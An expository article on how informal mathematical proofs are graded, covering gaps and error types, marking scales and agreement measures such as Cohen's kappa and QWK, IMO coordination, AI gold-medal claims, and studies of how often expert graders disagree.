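# Grading informal mathematical proofs without formal verification

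## What makes an informal proof correct, and how agreement between graders is measured

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement follows from things already known or assumed. Mathematicians write nearly all of their proofs in prose mixed with symbols, and other people, such as school olympiad markers, journal referees and lecturers marking exams, judge those proofs by reading them. Language models now also write such proofs in quantity, and researchers use other language models to mark them. Grading a proof means deciding whether the argument works and, on some scales, how much of it works. There is usually a right answer, but no program can check ordinary prose the way it compares a number with an answer key, so the verdict depends on a human or machine grader, who can miss a mistake.

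### Informal and formal proofs

An *informal* proof uses natural language and ordinary notation and leaves some steps for the reader to fill in, but it can still be entirely rigorous. A *formal* proof is a derivation in a fixed logical language, with every step explicit, so that a program can check it.

*A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) uses the example of Euclid's theorem that there is no largest prime. The theorem has a short informal proof. Take any positive whole number n, and let m = n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Some prime p divides m. If p were at most n, it would divide n!, and so it would divide m − n! = 1, which is impossible. So p is larger than n.

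Anyone with a little number theory accepts this, although it leaves out a good deal: that m is at least 2, that every number from 2 upwards has a prime divisor, that a number which divides two others divides their difference. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in wide use for formal proofs, the author has to prove each of these or cite a proof from a library. The theorem itself becomes

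```
theorem primes_unbounded (n : Nat) : ∃ p, Prime p ∧ p ≥ n
```

which reads: for every natural number n there is a p that is prime and at least n. DeDeo and Duede's Lean version spends its opening lines showing that m is at least 2, a point that few textbooks would stop to mention. For harder theorems the difference in bulk is large. The informal proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result in additive combinatorics, runs to about 13,000 words and has seventeen labelled statements, or roughly a hundred if one also counts numbered formulae and definitions in the prose. DeDeo and Duede count at least 910 in its Lean counterpart.

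In *autoformalization*, a model translates informal mathematics into a formal language such as Lean. This would remove the need for graders if it required few resources and the translation were always faithful, meaning that the formal version makes the same statements and the same argument as the text. Neither condition holds in general, and a formal proof of a theorem need not show that the original informal proof is correct.

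The usual starting point in philosophy is the Standard View, which holds that an informal proof is correct if someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, reject this as an account of why proofs matter. They argue that logicians designed formal systems to capture reasoning that mathematicians already accepted, so the match between the two is an achievement of logic and not the source of a proof's value. This dispute matters less for grading, because Weatherall and Wolfson grant that people can generally formalize a proof that is mathematically correct. Neither view gives graders a test they could apply quickly to a written proof. Weatherall and Wolfson also discuss a condition from the philosopher Kenny Easwaran that is closer to the grader's position, which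 is that a relevant expert should become convinced "just by consideration of each of the steps in the proof".

### Gaps

Whether an informal proof is correct then depends on which steps its author may leave out. In *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, Hamami tries three definitions of a gap based on formal derivations and finds a problem with each. If a gap is any step without an explicit formal derivation, nearly every published proof is full of gaps. If a gap is a step for which no formal derivation exists, a one-line "proof" of the prime number theorem from the axioms has no gap, because a formal derivation of the theorem exists. The third definition requires the derivation to be routine, but formalizing an ordinary proof is almost never routine, and Hamami concludes that the requirement has no precise meaning yet.

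For graders, a workable definition of a *gap* is a step that the proof does not justify and that its intended reader could not routinely fill in. The same omission can therefore be a gap in a first-year exam script but not in a research article.

Philosophers often use "gap" more broadly, for any omission. Don Fallis, whose classification Hamami adopts, distinguishes three kinds. In an *inferential* gap, the argument that the mathematician has in mind is not a proof. In an *enthymematic* gap, the author has a proof in mind but does not write all of it down. In an *untraversed* gap, the author has not tried to check every step directly. For *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, Andersen (2020) interviewed mathematicians about their refereeing and reports that authors often leave gaps on purpose. A grader sees only the written proof, so cannot tell an omission that the author could fill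 from one that the author never checked.

### False statements, unjustified steps, slips and bad writing

A *false statement* is the plainest defect, though not always easy to see. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, a collection of over 5,000 model-written proofs with human verdicts, print a specimen by R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For positive numbers a, b, c with product 1, the model shows correctly that

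$$\frac{a+b}{a+b+1}+\frac{b+c}{b+c+1}+\frac{c+a}{c+a+1}\;\ge\; 3-\frac{S}{3},\qquad S=\sqrt[3]{a}+\sqrt[3]{b}+\sqrt[3]{c}.$$

The next step in the proof, that S is at least 3, is also correct. From this the proof concludes that the left side is at least 3 − 1 = 2. But a larger S makes the right side smaller. At a = 8, b = 1, c = 1/8 the right side is about 1.83, so the chain of inequalities does not prove the bound of 2. The conclusion is true by a different argument, so a reader who checked only the last line would find nothing wrong.

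An *unjustified step* is a gap in the sense above, a claim that may well be true but for which the proof gives no adequate reason. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes model proofs that read fluently but go wrong in a few claims that the rest of the proof depends on. In its audit of eight proofs by one model, every failure came from a premise the model had introduced without support.

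A *repairable slip* is a local mistake, such as a wrong index or sign, that a reader can correct without changing the rest of the proof. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts with doctoral-level training separate these "recoverable" errors from "fatal" ones, which invalidate the whole argument. The experts had to read each proof to the end, because the first error in a model's proof is often minor and the fatal one comes later. *Poor exposition* means that the mathematics is correct but hard to follow. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the evaluation platform MathArena, treats exposition as an aspect of quality independent of correctness.

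The borders between these are not sharp, as Euclid's theorem shows. DeDeo and Duede give a flawed proof which supposes that N is the largest prime, multiplies all the numbers up to N, adds one, observes that no number from 2 to N divides the result M, and infers that M is prime. They count the inference as an error, and it does fail in general, since 5! + 1 = 121 = 11 × 11. But a lenient marker could reply that if no prime exceeds N, a composite M would need a prime factor no greater than N, and it has none, so one extra line would repair the step. A marker cannot tell from the text whether the author had that line in mind or believed the false general rule.

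Grading prompts treat such cases in opposite ways. One prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tells a model to stop at the first incorrect step or unjustified leap and give its verdict. A prompt in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tells a model to report a mistake only if the conclusion or a later step depends on it, or if fixing it would require something substantial that is missing from the paper. That prompt also tells the model to let terseness and minor slips pass, however many there are. A proof with one harmless slip could easily fail under the first prompt and pass under the second, even when the graders agree about the mathematics.

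Most bad proofs clearly fail. *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics, identifies the main fault in each of 2,945 model attempts that earned less than full credit. In 41.2% the central idea was missing, and in 20.0% the model tried to prove the wrong claim. False lemmas account for 9.8% and unjustified leaps for 4.9%.

### Why a right answer does not show a right proof

Many contests ask only for a number, which a program can check. A solver can get the number right without a proof, for instance by working out small cases and guessing the pattern, or by finding the best arrangement without showing that it is the best. To see how often this happens, Dekoninck and colleagues took problems from answer-only contests of 2025, kept the solutions in which a model had reached the correct answer, and had people grade the reasoning. Requiring a valid proof lowered final-answer accuracy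 by about 8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and almost 30% for OpenAI's o3, though Dekoninck and colleagues do not specify whether these are percentage points. The two models had scored about the same on answers alone, so the large difference between them appeared only when the proofs were graded.

Both models date from the first half of 2025 and are several generations old, so their percentages are not a guide to current systems. The contests have also lost most of their value as tests. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 97% on two of them, the AIME and the HMMT, by May 2026. On the proof problems in *AdvancedMathBench*, the same model at its highest reasoning setting scored 64.5% at undergraduate level and 48.9% at the level of doctoral qualifying examinations. The lower scores can't be attributed to the proof requirement alone, because the problems are also different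 and harder, and an automatic grader marked the proofs. Many problems ("show that...") also have no final answer to check.

Proof grading therefore falls between tasks that can be checked automatically, such as marking numerical answers, programs with test suites, and Lean proofs, and tasks such as judging a poem, where two competent readers can disagree without either being mistaken. Graders of proofs also disagree, but usually one of them is wrong. When the judges of the Open Proof Corpus disagreed, it was mostly because one of them had overlooked an error.

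### Marks, and the two ways to be wrong

The simplest scale is *pass/fail*. Olympiads and many benchmarks instead mark from *0 to 7*, with 7 for a complete proof and lower marks for partial progress. The two scales can give different results for the same work. If a model writes ten proofs and each earns 6 out of 7, its average is 86%, but its pass rate is zero if only a 7 counts as a pass. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found a smaller gap in university-level analysis, where models often averaged about 0.88 of the available marks but had lower pass rates at its threshold of 0.9.

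A pass/fail grader can make a *false acceptance*, which is passing an incorrect proof, or a *false rejection*, which is failing a correct one. Both error rates matter because a grader's overall accuracy depends on how many of the proofs are correct. On Kong and colleagues' test set, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs and rejected 37.9% of the invalid ones. A grader with those rates would be right about 91% of the time if nine in ten proofs were correct, but about 44% of the time if one in ten were. (The set is harder than ordinary proofs because its makers kept those on which an automatic checker wavered.) Kong and colleagues summarize performance with the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate for valid proofs and the rejection rate for invalid ones, here 54.4%, which stays low when either rate is low.

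### Measures of agreement

Often nobody knows the true verdict, and researchers compare two graders with each other, or a model with an expert. Agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy, since two graders who overlook the same error agree about it perfectly. Suppose that graders A and B mark the same n proofs, and that A gives proof i the mark $x_i$ and B gives it $y_i$. *Exact agreement* is the share of proofs with $x_i = y_i$. *Mean absolute error* is the average distance between the marks:

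$$\text{MAE}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i-y_i|.$$

*Pearson correlation* measures how closely the marks follow a straight line when plotted against each other, with $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the two averages:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

Correlation is unaffected by a constant difference in severity between graders. Suppose A gives seven proofs the marks 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and B gives each of them one mark more. Then r = 1, the maximum, while exact agreement is 0 and the mean absolute error is 1. Researchers who want to detect such a difference also report the *bias*, the average of $y_i - x_i$, which here is +1.

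Exact agreement has a weakness of its own, which is that graders agree partly by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect if each grader kept the same overall proportions of marks but handed them out independently of the other. Say that A and B each pass 90 proofs out of 100 and agree on 90 of the 100. By chance they would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so $p_e$ is 82% and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. The low figure is fair. With these totals, A and B both pass 85 proofs and both fail 5, and each fails 5 that the other passes. Of the 15 proofs that at least one of them fails, they agree on only 5. Had each passed 50 proofs out of 100, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

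On a 0 to 7 scale plain kappa treats a 6 against a 7 as no better than a 0 against a 7. *Quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK) penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. In the form that Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, use,

$$\text{QWK}=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}E_{ij}},\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2},$$

where i and j now stand for marks, $O_{ij}$ is the number of proofs to which A gave i and B gave j, $E_{ij}$ is the number to expect by chance, and N is the number of possible marks, which is 8. A value of 1 means identical marks and 0 means no better than chance. With only two possible marks the formula reduces to Cohen's kappa.

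QWK depends on how widely the marks spread. For the graders who were always one mark apart, with A's marks running from 0 to 6 and B's from 1 to 7, the average squared difference is 1 and the average expected by chance is 9, so QWK is 1 − 1/9 = 0.89. If A instead gives half of the proofs a 5 and half a 6, and B is still always one mark higher, the average expected by chance is only 1.5. QWK then drops to 1 − 1/1.5 = 0.33, although A and B differ by as much as before.

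Figures from different measures are not comparable, even for the same marks. In a study by Ospanov and colleagues, two annotators graded 48 olympiad solutions with an exact agreement of 0.58, a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.76 and a correlation of 0.89. Ospanov and colleagues adopt a minimum QWK of 0.70 for model graders from work on automated scoring in education, but caution that this is not a universal rule.

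## How olympiads mark proofs

School olympiads mark hundreds of proofs of the same few statements within days, and they use an elaborate procedure to keep the marks consistent. At the largest, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), each country may send up to six contestants, who write in their own languages. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems. Each solution earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so a perfect total is 42.

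### One script at the IMO

The IMO officially calls its marking procedure *coordination*. Its General Regulations, in a copy posted for the 2015 contest, set out the stages. Evan Chen, who blogs as vEnhance, coordinated one problem in 2024 and another in 2025, and describes the work in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025).

The host country provides the markers, who are called *coordinators*. Each problem has its own group of coordinators under a *problem captain*, and a chief coordinator oversees all the groups. Before the contest, the coordinators draft a marking scheme for each problem, which the Jury (the leaders of the national teams, plus a chair) has to approve. Chen's groups began by trying to solve the problem themselves. They then had to guess what contestants would write, because no scripts existed yet. Chen considers this one of the hardest parts of the job.

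Chen's problem in 2024 was about a snail called Turbo, who has to cross a grid from the top row to the bottom. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no two monsters share a column. When Turbo meets a monster, he goes back to the top and starts a new attempt, remembering where the monster was. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees he can cross, which is three.

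Part of the solution is easy. Turbo uses his first attempt to walk along the second row until he meets its monster. Suppose it is not at either end of the row. The third row has only one monster, so at least one of the two cells diagonally below the first monster is free. Turbo tries to go round one side and, if that fails, the other. Once he is directly below the first monster, he can walk straight down, because its column has no other monster. If the first monster is at an end of the row, only one side is open and he needs a cleverer route.

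The marking scheme had eleven items, A to K, but only two mattered for almost all scripts. Item G gave 1 point for the idea behind the easier case, and item H gave 1 point for the idea behind the harder one. The coordinators had classified every optimal strategy, so they knew roughly what any correct solution had to look like, but the first draft of the scheme still took them most of a day. The wording they settled on was long-winded but mathematically rigorous, with an appendix of figures.

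If a script solves only the easier case, the team's leader and deputy leader assess it against the scheme, and the coordinators do so independently. In 2024 Chen received the scripts the afternoon before meetings were due to start, and read from about 3 p.m. to 1 a.m. Many were in languages Chen did not know, but the drawings often made the argument clear, and leaders translate where necessary. After both sides have assessed the script, two coordinators meet the leader and deputy. This script would normally get 1 point, for item G. If the leader thought it also deserved item H, the coordinators would refer to the appendix. Chen spent most of several meetings explaining how the scheme defined the two items.

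When the leader and the coordinators agree on a mark, they sign a form recording it. If they can't agree, the problem captain tries to settle the dispute, and then the chief coordinator does. If the leader still objects, the chief coordinator recommends a mark to the Jury, which decides. Disputes rarely get that far. In 2024 the coordinators never had to consider taking one to the final Jury meeting. In 2025 Chen's problem had a strict marking scheme, and several disputes ended once the problem captain came over and confirmed to the leader that the scheme really was that strict.

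Because the coordinators write the scheme first, it can fail to cover what contestants do. Chen's 2025 problem asked for the smallest constant bounding a family of functions. The group argued at length about a deduction that, as far as Chen knows, applied to no script. It had not prepared for scripts whose example function was wrong at a single value, or whose constant was too low because of a small, fixable slip.

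The European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) has much the same system as the IMO. At EGMO 2020, the leader, the deputy and two coordinators were all planned to check every solution against the marking scheme, then compare marks and reach a consensus. The IMO regulations require the same two independent assessments but do not specify how many coordinators must read a script before the meeting. Under EGMO's *Guidelines for the Appeal Committee*, the last stage of an appeal goes to a committee of seven leaders, whereas at the IMO it goes to the whole Jury. Both sides argue for a mark, and a committee member who is a party to the appeal steps aside. The committee must follow the approved scheme unless the chair of the Jury and the chief coordinator allow a change.

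### Solved or not solved

The 0 to 7 scale looks like a measure of how much of the problem a contestant has done, but markers traditionally use it differently. As Chen (2025), in *Guidance for problem captains*, explains, most schemes first separate scripts that essentially solve the problem from scripts that do not. A script of the first kind, a "7−" in markers' jargon, starts from 7 and loses points for its faults. A script of the second kind, a "0+", starts from 0 and gains points for progress. Chen's *Contest Rules FAQs* gives the usual meaning of each mark at the IMO and at the USAMO, the United States' national olympiad:

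| Mark | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| 7 | The problem is solved |
| 6 | A tiny slip that the contestant could have repaired |
| 5 | A small gap or mistake, away from the central argument |
| 2 | A lot of genuine progress |
| 1 | Significant progress that is not trivial |
| 0 | Special cases, routine work, or many pages that lead nowhere |

Marks of 3 and 4 are rare. Markers use them for some two-part problems and for unusual scripts where it is hard to tell whether the contestant has essentially solved the problem.

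The middle of the scale is left nearly empty because the six marks are added up to rank contestants. If incomplete work earns at most 2, a total is roughly seven times the number of problems solved. Chen gives an example of how more generous partial marks can distort the ranking. One contestant solves problems 1 and 2 and gets 14. Another solves problems 1 and 3, gets 5 points for fragments of problem 2 because that problem's captain was generous, and finishes on 19. Both solved two problems, and the difference comes from one marking scheme. The drawback of the traditional scale is that the mark for a borderline script depends heavily on one judgement, since two markers who disagree about whether the problem is essentially solved will usually be at least three points apart.

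To keep the two groups separate, schemes often don't simply add the points for each part. In what markers call a "2 + 2 = 7" scheme, either half of a problem earns 2 points alone and both together earn 7. Chen has also seen 1 + 1 = 7 and 3 + 5 = 7. A scheme may list several opening observations at a point each and cap the total at 2, or apply only the largest of several deductions. A step that loses a point when omitted doesn't necessarily earn one on its own. A contestant might lose 1 point for leaving out the base case of an induction in an otherwise complete proof, but may get nothing for proving only the base case.

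Many problems have more than one solution, so the scheme has a separate list of items for each broad approach, and a script gets the highest total it can reach under any one of them. Markers do not add points from different approaches, because two half-finished solutions are not a proof. Chen argues that a scheme should cover the normal scripts and leave the strange ones, which fit none of the lists, to the problem captain, who sees them all and can treat them consistently.

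Not every contest follows this tradition. In *Against exploitable rubrics* (2024), Chen complains that more and more IMO schemes divide the 7 points into pieces and add up whatever a contestant has earned. One item from 2018 gave a point for showing that none of the numbers in the problem could be zero. Contestants who know that such items exist have a reason to work through small cases with no intention of solving the problem, or to write down every easy observation in the hope that one earns a point. Under the older kind of scheme, the best strategy is to solve as many problems as possible.

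Chen makes the same argument about coordinate geometry, where a contestant can replace a geometric argument with a long calculation. By IMO tradition, an unfinished calculation earns no marks for the algebra. A contestant who gives up on hopeless algebra should not score lower than one who fills five pages with it and then writes that the result follows. The usual reply is that generous marks encourage students who solve little, and Chen partly accepts this for the easiest problem of each day. The concern about incentives is still persuasive, and it applies to any person or machine that has learned what a grader rewards.

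### A published scheme and a flawed solution

IMO marking schemes are confidential, but Chen's contest, the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), publishes its schemes. Problem 2 in 2021 was to find all whole numbers n ≥ 1 such that $2^n-1$ has exactly n positive divisors. The answers are 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 and 32.

Consider a script that starts like the first official solution. It writes $n=2^k m$ with m odd and factorises:

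$$2^n-1=(2^m-1)(2^m+1)(2^{2m}+1)\cdots(2^{2^{k-1}m}+1).$$

No two of the k + 1 factors share a prime, so the number of divisors of their product is the product of their numbers of divisors. Only a square has an odd number of divisors. So if none of the factors were a square, the product's number of divisors would be divisible by $2^{k+1}$. But the product is supposed to have n divisors, and $2^k$ is the highest power of 2 that divides n. Hence one of the factors is a square.

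The script next states, without proof, that $2^r-1$ is a square only when r = 1, and $2^r+1$ only when r = 3. This is true, and it leaves m = 1 or m = 3. The script shows correctly that m = 3 gives only n = 6. When m = 1, n is a power of 2 and the factors after the first are 3, 5, 17, 257 and so on. The script correctly states that each of these must be prime for n to work, but then claims that all numbers in this sequence are prime and concludes that every power of 2 works. That is false, because $2^{32}+1=641\times 6{,}700{,}417$, so the powers of 2 from 64 upwards all fail.

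The scheme deducts 1 point each for stating the fact about squares without proof, for claiming that all powers of 2 work, and for giving a wrong set of answers in an otherwise correct solution. A complete solution loses only the largest deduction that applies, not their sum, so the script should get 6.

Suppose another contestant stops after reaching m = 1 or 3, but lists the seven correct answers, found by trying small cases. The scheme gives 0 points for the answers. It gives 2 points for proving that one factor is a square and 3 for proving that m is 1 or 3, and only the larger counts. The contestant gets 3 points if they prove the fact about squares, and 2 if they only assert it. A program that compared final answers would pass this script and fail the one that earned 6.

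The scheme also settles in advance whether contestants must prove some of the facts they use. They may cite Mihăilescu's theorem, which says that 8 and 9 are the only consecutive perfect powers, instead of proving the fact about squares. They may also say it is well known that the early numbers in the sequence are prime and that $2^{32}+1$ is not. Without the scheme, two competent markers could easily disagree about whether these citations were enough.

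### What coordination adds, and what it costs

The USAMO has no appeals. Coordination gives each script an advocate, the contestant's leader, who can read the contestant's language and has time to work out what an unclear page means. According to *Contest Rules FAQs*, leaders often work hard to see how an unusual partial solution could be completed. This should reduce false rejections of arguments that are hard to follow. Coordinators must be equally strict with every country, and seeing many attempts at one problem helps them do this. Chen's table read about 100 scripts for the 2025 problem, whereas a leader sees at most six.

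The roles of leader and coordinator are less adversarial than they sound. As a coordinator at the online IMO of 2020, Chen quite often offered a higher mark than the leader had asked for, after deciphering a passage that matched an item in the marking scheme. The host country provides the coordinators, so to avoid a conflict of interest, the regulations have the host's own team marked by the leader and deputy of the country that proposed the problem, with help from the problem captain.

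Marking this way takes many people. EGMO 2020 needed about 40 coordinators for more than 1,200 solutions to its six problems. Each solution is read four times, which makes at least 4,800 readings, about 60 by each coordinator and the rest by leaders and deputies. The meetings take more time on top of that. A research group that wants marks for thousands of model-written proofs can't easily pay for this much work.

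A signed form does not prove that the mark is right, since both sides may have missed the same error. It records only the final mark, so it does not show how often the first readings differed.

### AI entries in 2025 and 2026

Two companies announced gold-medal scores for natural-language proofs at IMO 2025, using different graders. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that IMO coordinators marked the solutions of Google DeepMind's model by the criteria used for students. The model scored 35 points, with full marks on five problems. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirms the score in the announcement and says the graders found most of the solutions easy to follow.

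OpenAI also claimed 35 points, awarded by graders it had arranged itself. In a statement that Willison quotes, the company says that three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and that a score became final only when all three agreed. This resembles coordination in that the graders read the proofs separately before they conferred. But the company had an interest in the result, and no outside body had approved the marks. Scientific American reported that OpenAI did post the proofs online for anyone to check.

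Some of the people who had marked the students' scripts objected to the word "official". In *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, one of them describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to evaluate scripts on the spot. Those coordinators had no confidential marking schemes with them, no leaders to argue with and no problem captain to keep the marks consistent. Another grader, in *IMO 2025* (2025), calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because asking a couple of coordinators is very different from using channels that all the responsible officials have endorsed. Neither grader says which company the representatives came from.

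Dolinar's statement is good evidence that the IMO endorsed DeepMind's score, but it does not show how closely the marking followed the normal procedure. Any departure probably made little difference for these scripts, because both companies claimed five complete solutions and nothing for the sixth problem. A marking scheme matters most when a solution is incomplete, and a competent reader can give a clear, complete proof 7 points without a scheme.

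However, DeepMind's announcement notes that the IMO's review did not cover the system or the process behind the answers. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quotes Dolinar as saying that, for AI entries in general, the IMO could not validate the computing power used, whether humans had been involved, or whether the results were reproducible. There was also no formal agreement on how companies should take part. The IMO publishes a student's mark even when it is zero, as the coordinator who described the closing party points out, but a company that did badly could have kept its result private.

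In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, each announced a perfect score of 42. *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, says that companies received the problems only after the students' exam and had to submit their solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that its solutions then went to the IMO organisers for grading. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) adds that this marking was separate from the students' contest and that, according to Xiaohongshu, nobody was allowed to choose among several of the model's solutions.

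The evidence for official marking is weaker for Huawei. In these reports, Huawei describes what its system can do but does not mention who graded it. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) says that both companies' entries went through the official process, but attributes this to unnamed analysts. None of the three reports quotes the organisers on either score. Xiaohongshu's claim is slightly more credible because it is specific enough for the IMO to deny easily. Still, both perfect scores rest on company statements and press reports, without the kind of public confirmation that Dolinar gave DeepMind. According to the same reports, the official scoreboard covers the students, and seven of the 666 scored 42.

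Four more perfect scores were reported unofficially in 2026. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the start-up Axiom Math, and reported 42 points for each. According to Jurnalul, the graders were AI agents based on Anthropic's model Claude. The scores therefore depend on how reliable these graders are and, in Anthropic's case, on whether they favour proofs by their own model family.

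## How often expert graders disagree

Olympiad records show only the mark agreed on during coordination. To measure how often experts disagree, researchers need two marks for the same proof from graders who have not discussed it. Such pairs exist for a few collections of model-written proofs and some university coursework. In other studies, mathematicians judged short arguments on their own and explained their verdicts.

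### The Open Proof Corpus

The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs by six language models, covering 1,010 problems. About 84% of the problems come from school contests and the rest from undergraduate ones. Dekoninck and colleagues recruited 13 judges, who graded the proofs over four weeks. All had competed at the IMO or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it. A judge saw the problem, an official solution if there was one, and the proof without the model's name, then labelled the proof correct or incorrect and gave a reason. Judges could decline to grade a proof or flag a verdict as uncertain. Fewer than 3% of the proofs were flagged.

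Under written rules, the judges were to mark a proof correct if it would earn at least 5 out of 7 points in ordinary marking, so an easily fixed slip in a calculation did not fail it. They were to mark a proof incorrect if it left out heavy algebra, extended a pattern without proving it, cited a theorem that the judge could not quickly find online, or called a step trivial when it was not obvious. The models had instructions not to skip steps, so the judges were to assume that a model that skipped one could not supply the missing argument. Dekoninck and colleagues settled these rules after a pilot in which four experienced judges graded about 300 proofs and asked about anything ambiguous.

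Two judges graded about 10% of the corpus and agreed on 90.4% of those proofs (±2.6 points, 95% confidence). A coordinator reviewed the disagreements. Most came from missed errors, so clearer instructions could not have prevented them. Nearly all of the remaining proofs had only one judge each.

### From agreement to an error rate

Dekoninck and colleagues use the agreement rate to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. Suppose that each judge gives the wrong verdict with probability p, independently of the other. The two verdicts match if both are right or both are wrong, so

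$$0.904=(1-p)^2+p^2.$$

This simplifies to p² − p + 0.048 = 0, and the smaller solution is

$$p=\frac{1-\sqrt{0.808}}{2}\approx 0.05.$$

(The other solution, 0.95, would mean the judges were nearly always wrong.) The confidence interval for the agreement rate gives a range for p of about 3.6% to 6.5%.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, however. Some errors are harder to spot than others, so a proof that fools one judge is more likely to fool the next, even if the two never speak. Let b be the share of proofs that both judges get wrong. Each judge is then wrong alone on a share p − b, and they disagree on 2(p − b) of the proofs. Setting this equal to the observed 9.6% gives

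$$p=0.048+b.$$

The agreement rate does not determine b. Suppose that 20% of the proofs contain a subtle error, and that each judge independently misses it 60% of the time and makes no other mistakes. The judges then disagree on 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of these proofs, or 9.6% of the whole corpus, which is the observed rate. But each judge misgrades 12% of the corpus, and both misgrade the same proof in 7.2% of it. If the judges missed the subtle errors only 40% of the time, they would disagree just as often, but each would misgrade 8% of the corpus. The estimate of 5% is therefore close to the lowest error rate that fits the data.

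Giving the judges the same AI-written summaries could have increased the number of mistakes they shared. After the first several hundred proofs, the judges also received a summary of each proof by o4-mini, an OpenAI model, with up to four possible problems but no verdict. They reported that the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. To check for bias, Dekoninck and colleagues compared o4-mini's own verdicts with the judges' verdicts before and after the change, and found no significant difference in agreement. But two judges who read the same list look hardest at the same places, so they may both miss an error that is not on it, and the check would not necessarily detect this.

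The mistakes are also unlikely to be spread evenly over the proofs. A judge who overlooks an error accepts an incorrect proof, so such mistakes occur only in the roughly 57% of the corpus that is incorrect. If all the judges' mistakes were of this kind, and independent, an incorrect proof would have about a 9% chance of passing a single reading.

### Finer scales

Graders have more room to disagree when they give marks from 0 to 7. For Trojan-Bench, Ospanov and colleagues took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO and planted errors in them, each meant to lose particular points in the marking scheme. Two annotators gave the same mark to 58% of the 48 solutions, and their marks were within one point on 85% and within two on 94%. They differed by three points or more on about three solutions, a gap that on the traditional olympiad scale can separate a solved problem from an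 unsolved one. Their average marks differed by only 0.08, so neither annotator was consistently stricter.

Ospanov and colleagues also had two experts grade 50 solutions in which a model had planted the errors. The experts gave the same mark 51% of the time, slightly less often than for the first set, but were never more than one point apart. The QWK was 0.78, close to the first set's 0.76. Both samples are so small that a single solution changes the exact agreement by about two percentage points.

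Coursework gives similar results. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied 30 students' answers to the hardest proof question on an assignment in an undergraduate computer science course. The question had five successive parts. One of three graduate teaching assistants and one of three undergraduate assistants graded each answer, choosing descriptions of the solution and the writing from separate fixed lists. The two graders chose the same description of the solution for 130 of the 150 parts (86.67%) and the same description of the writing 95.33% of the time.

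The assistants agreed about every solution to the second part but only 70% of the solutions to the fourth, so an overall agreement rate depends heavily on which questions the graders mark. As in the Open Proof Corpus, disagreements often arose because one grader had missed an error.

### How mathematicians miss errors

*How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) gives some idea of how experts miss errors. Weber asked eight mathematicians to think aloud while they judged up to eight arguments in number theory, which none of them researched. Altogether they read 225 statements that a reader might question, and they accepted 122 of these immediately, without comment.

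In another 77 cases, the mathematicians were unsure at first and then found a reason to accept the statement. They worked out something close to a full proof of the step in only 15 of these cases. More often they relied on an informal explanation, and in 19 cases they relied on examples alone. One mathematician, for instance, read the claim that $3^a+1$ leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 whenever a is even. He tried a = 2, got 10, and accepted the claim. The claim is true, but the same check would also support the false claim that $3^a+1$ leaves remainder 10 on division by 16 for every even a, which fails at a = 4.

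These shortcuts save time and usually work. For six of Weber's eight arguments, every mathematician who read the argument and felt able to judge it gave the same verdict. One mathematician rejected a seventh, a proof that the others accepted, because its first three lines were awkward.

### Different standards

The eight mathematicians disagreed about the eighth argument, a student's proof that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. The student writes n² = 3x, rewrites this as n · n = 3x, and concludes that 3 divides n. The proof leaves out the reason, which is that a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. All eight noticed the gap and knew how to fill it. Five rejected the proof, each with some reservation. One who accepted it still thought the student should have mentioned that 3 is prime.

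Weber attributes the difficulty to the task, because the mathematicians did not know which theorems the student's course had already covered. If the student could assume the fact about primes, the proof was only terse; otherwise, it skipped the only difficult step. One mathematician said it would be silly to set the exercise for students who had already seen the theorem. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians evaluations of proof* (2021) also finds, from interviews, that mathematicians' verdicts on student work depend on the goals of the course, the instructor's expectations and the type of assessment.

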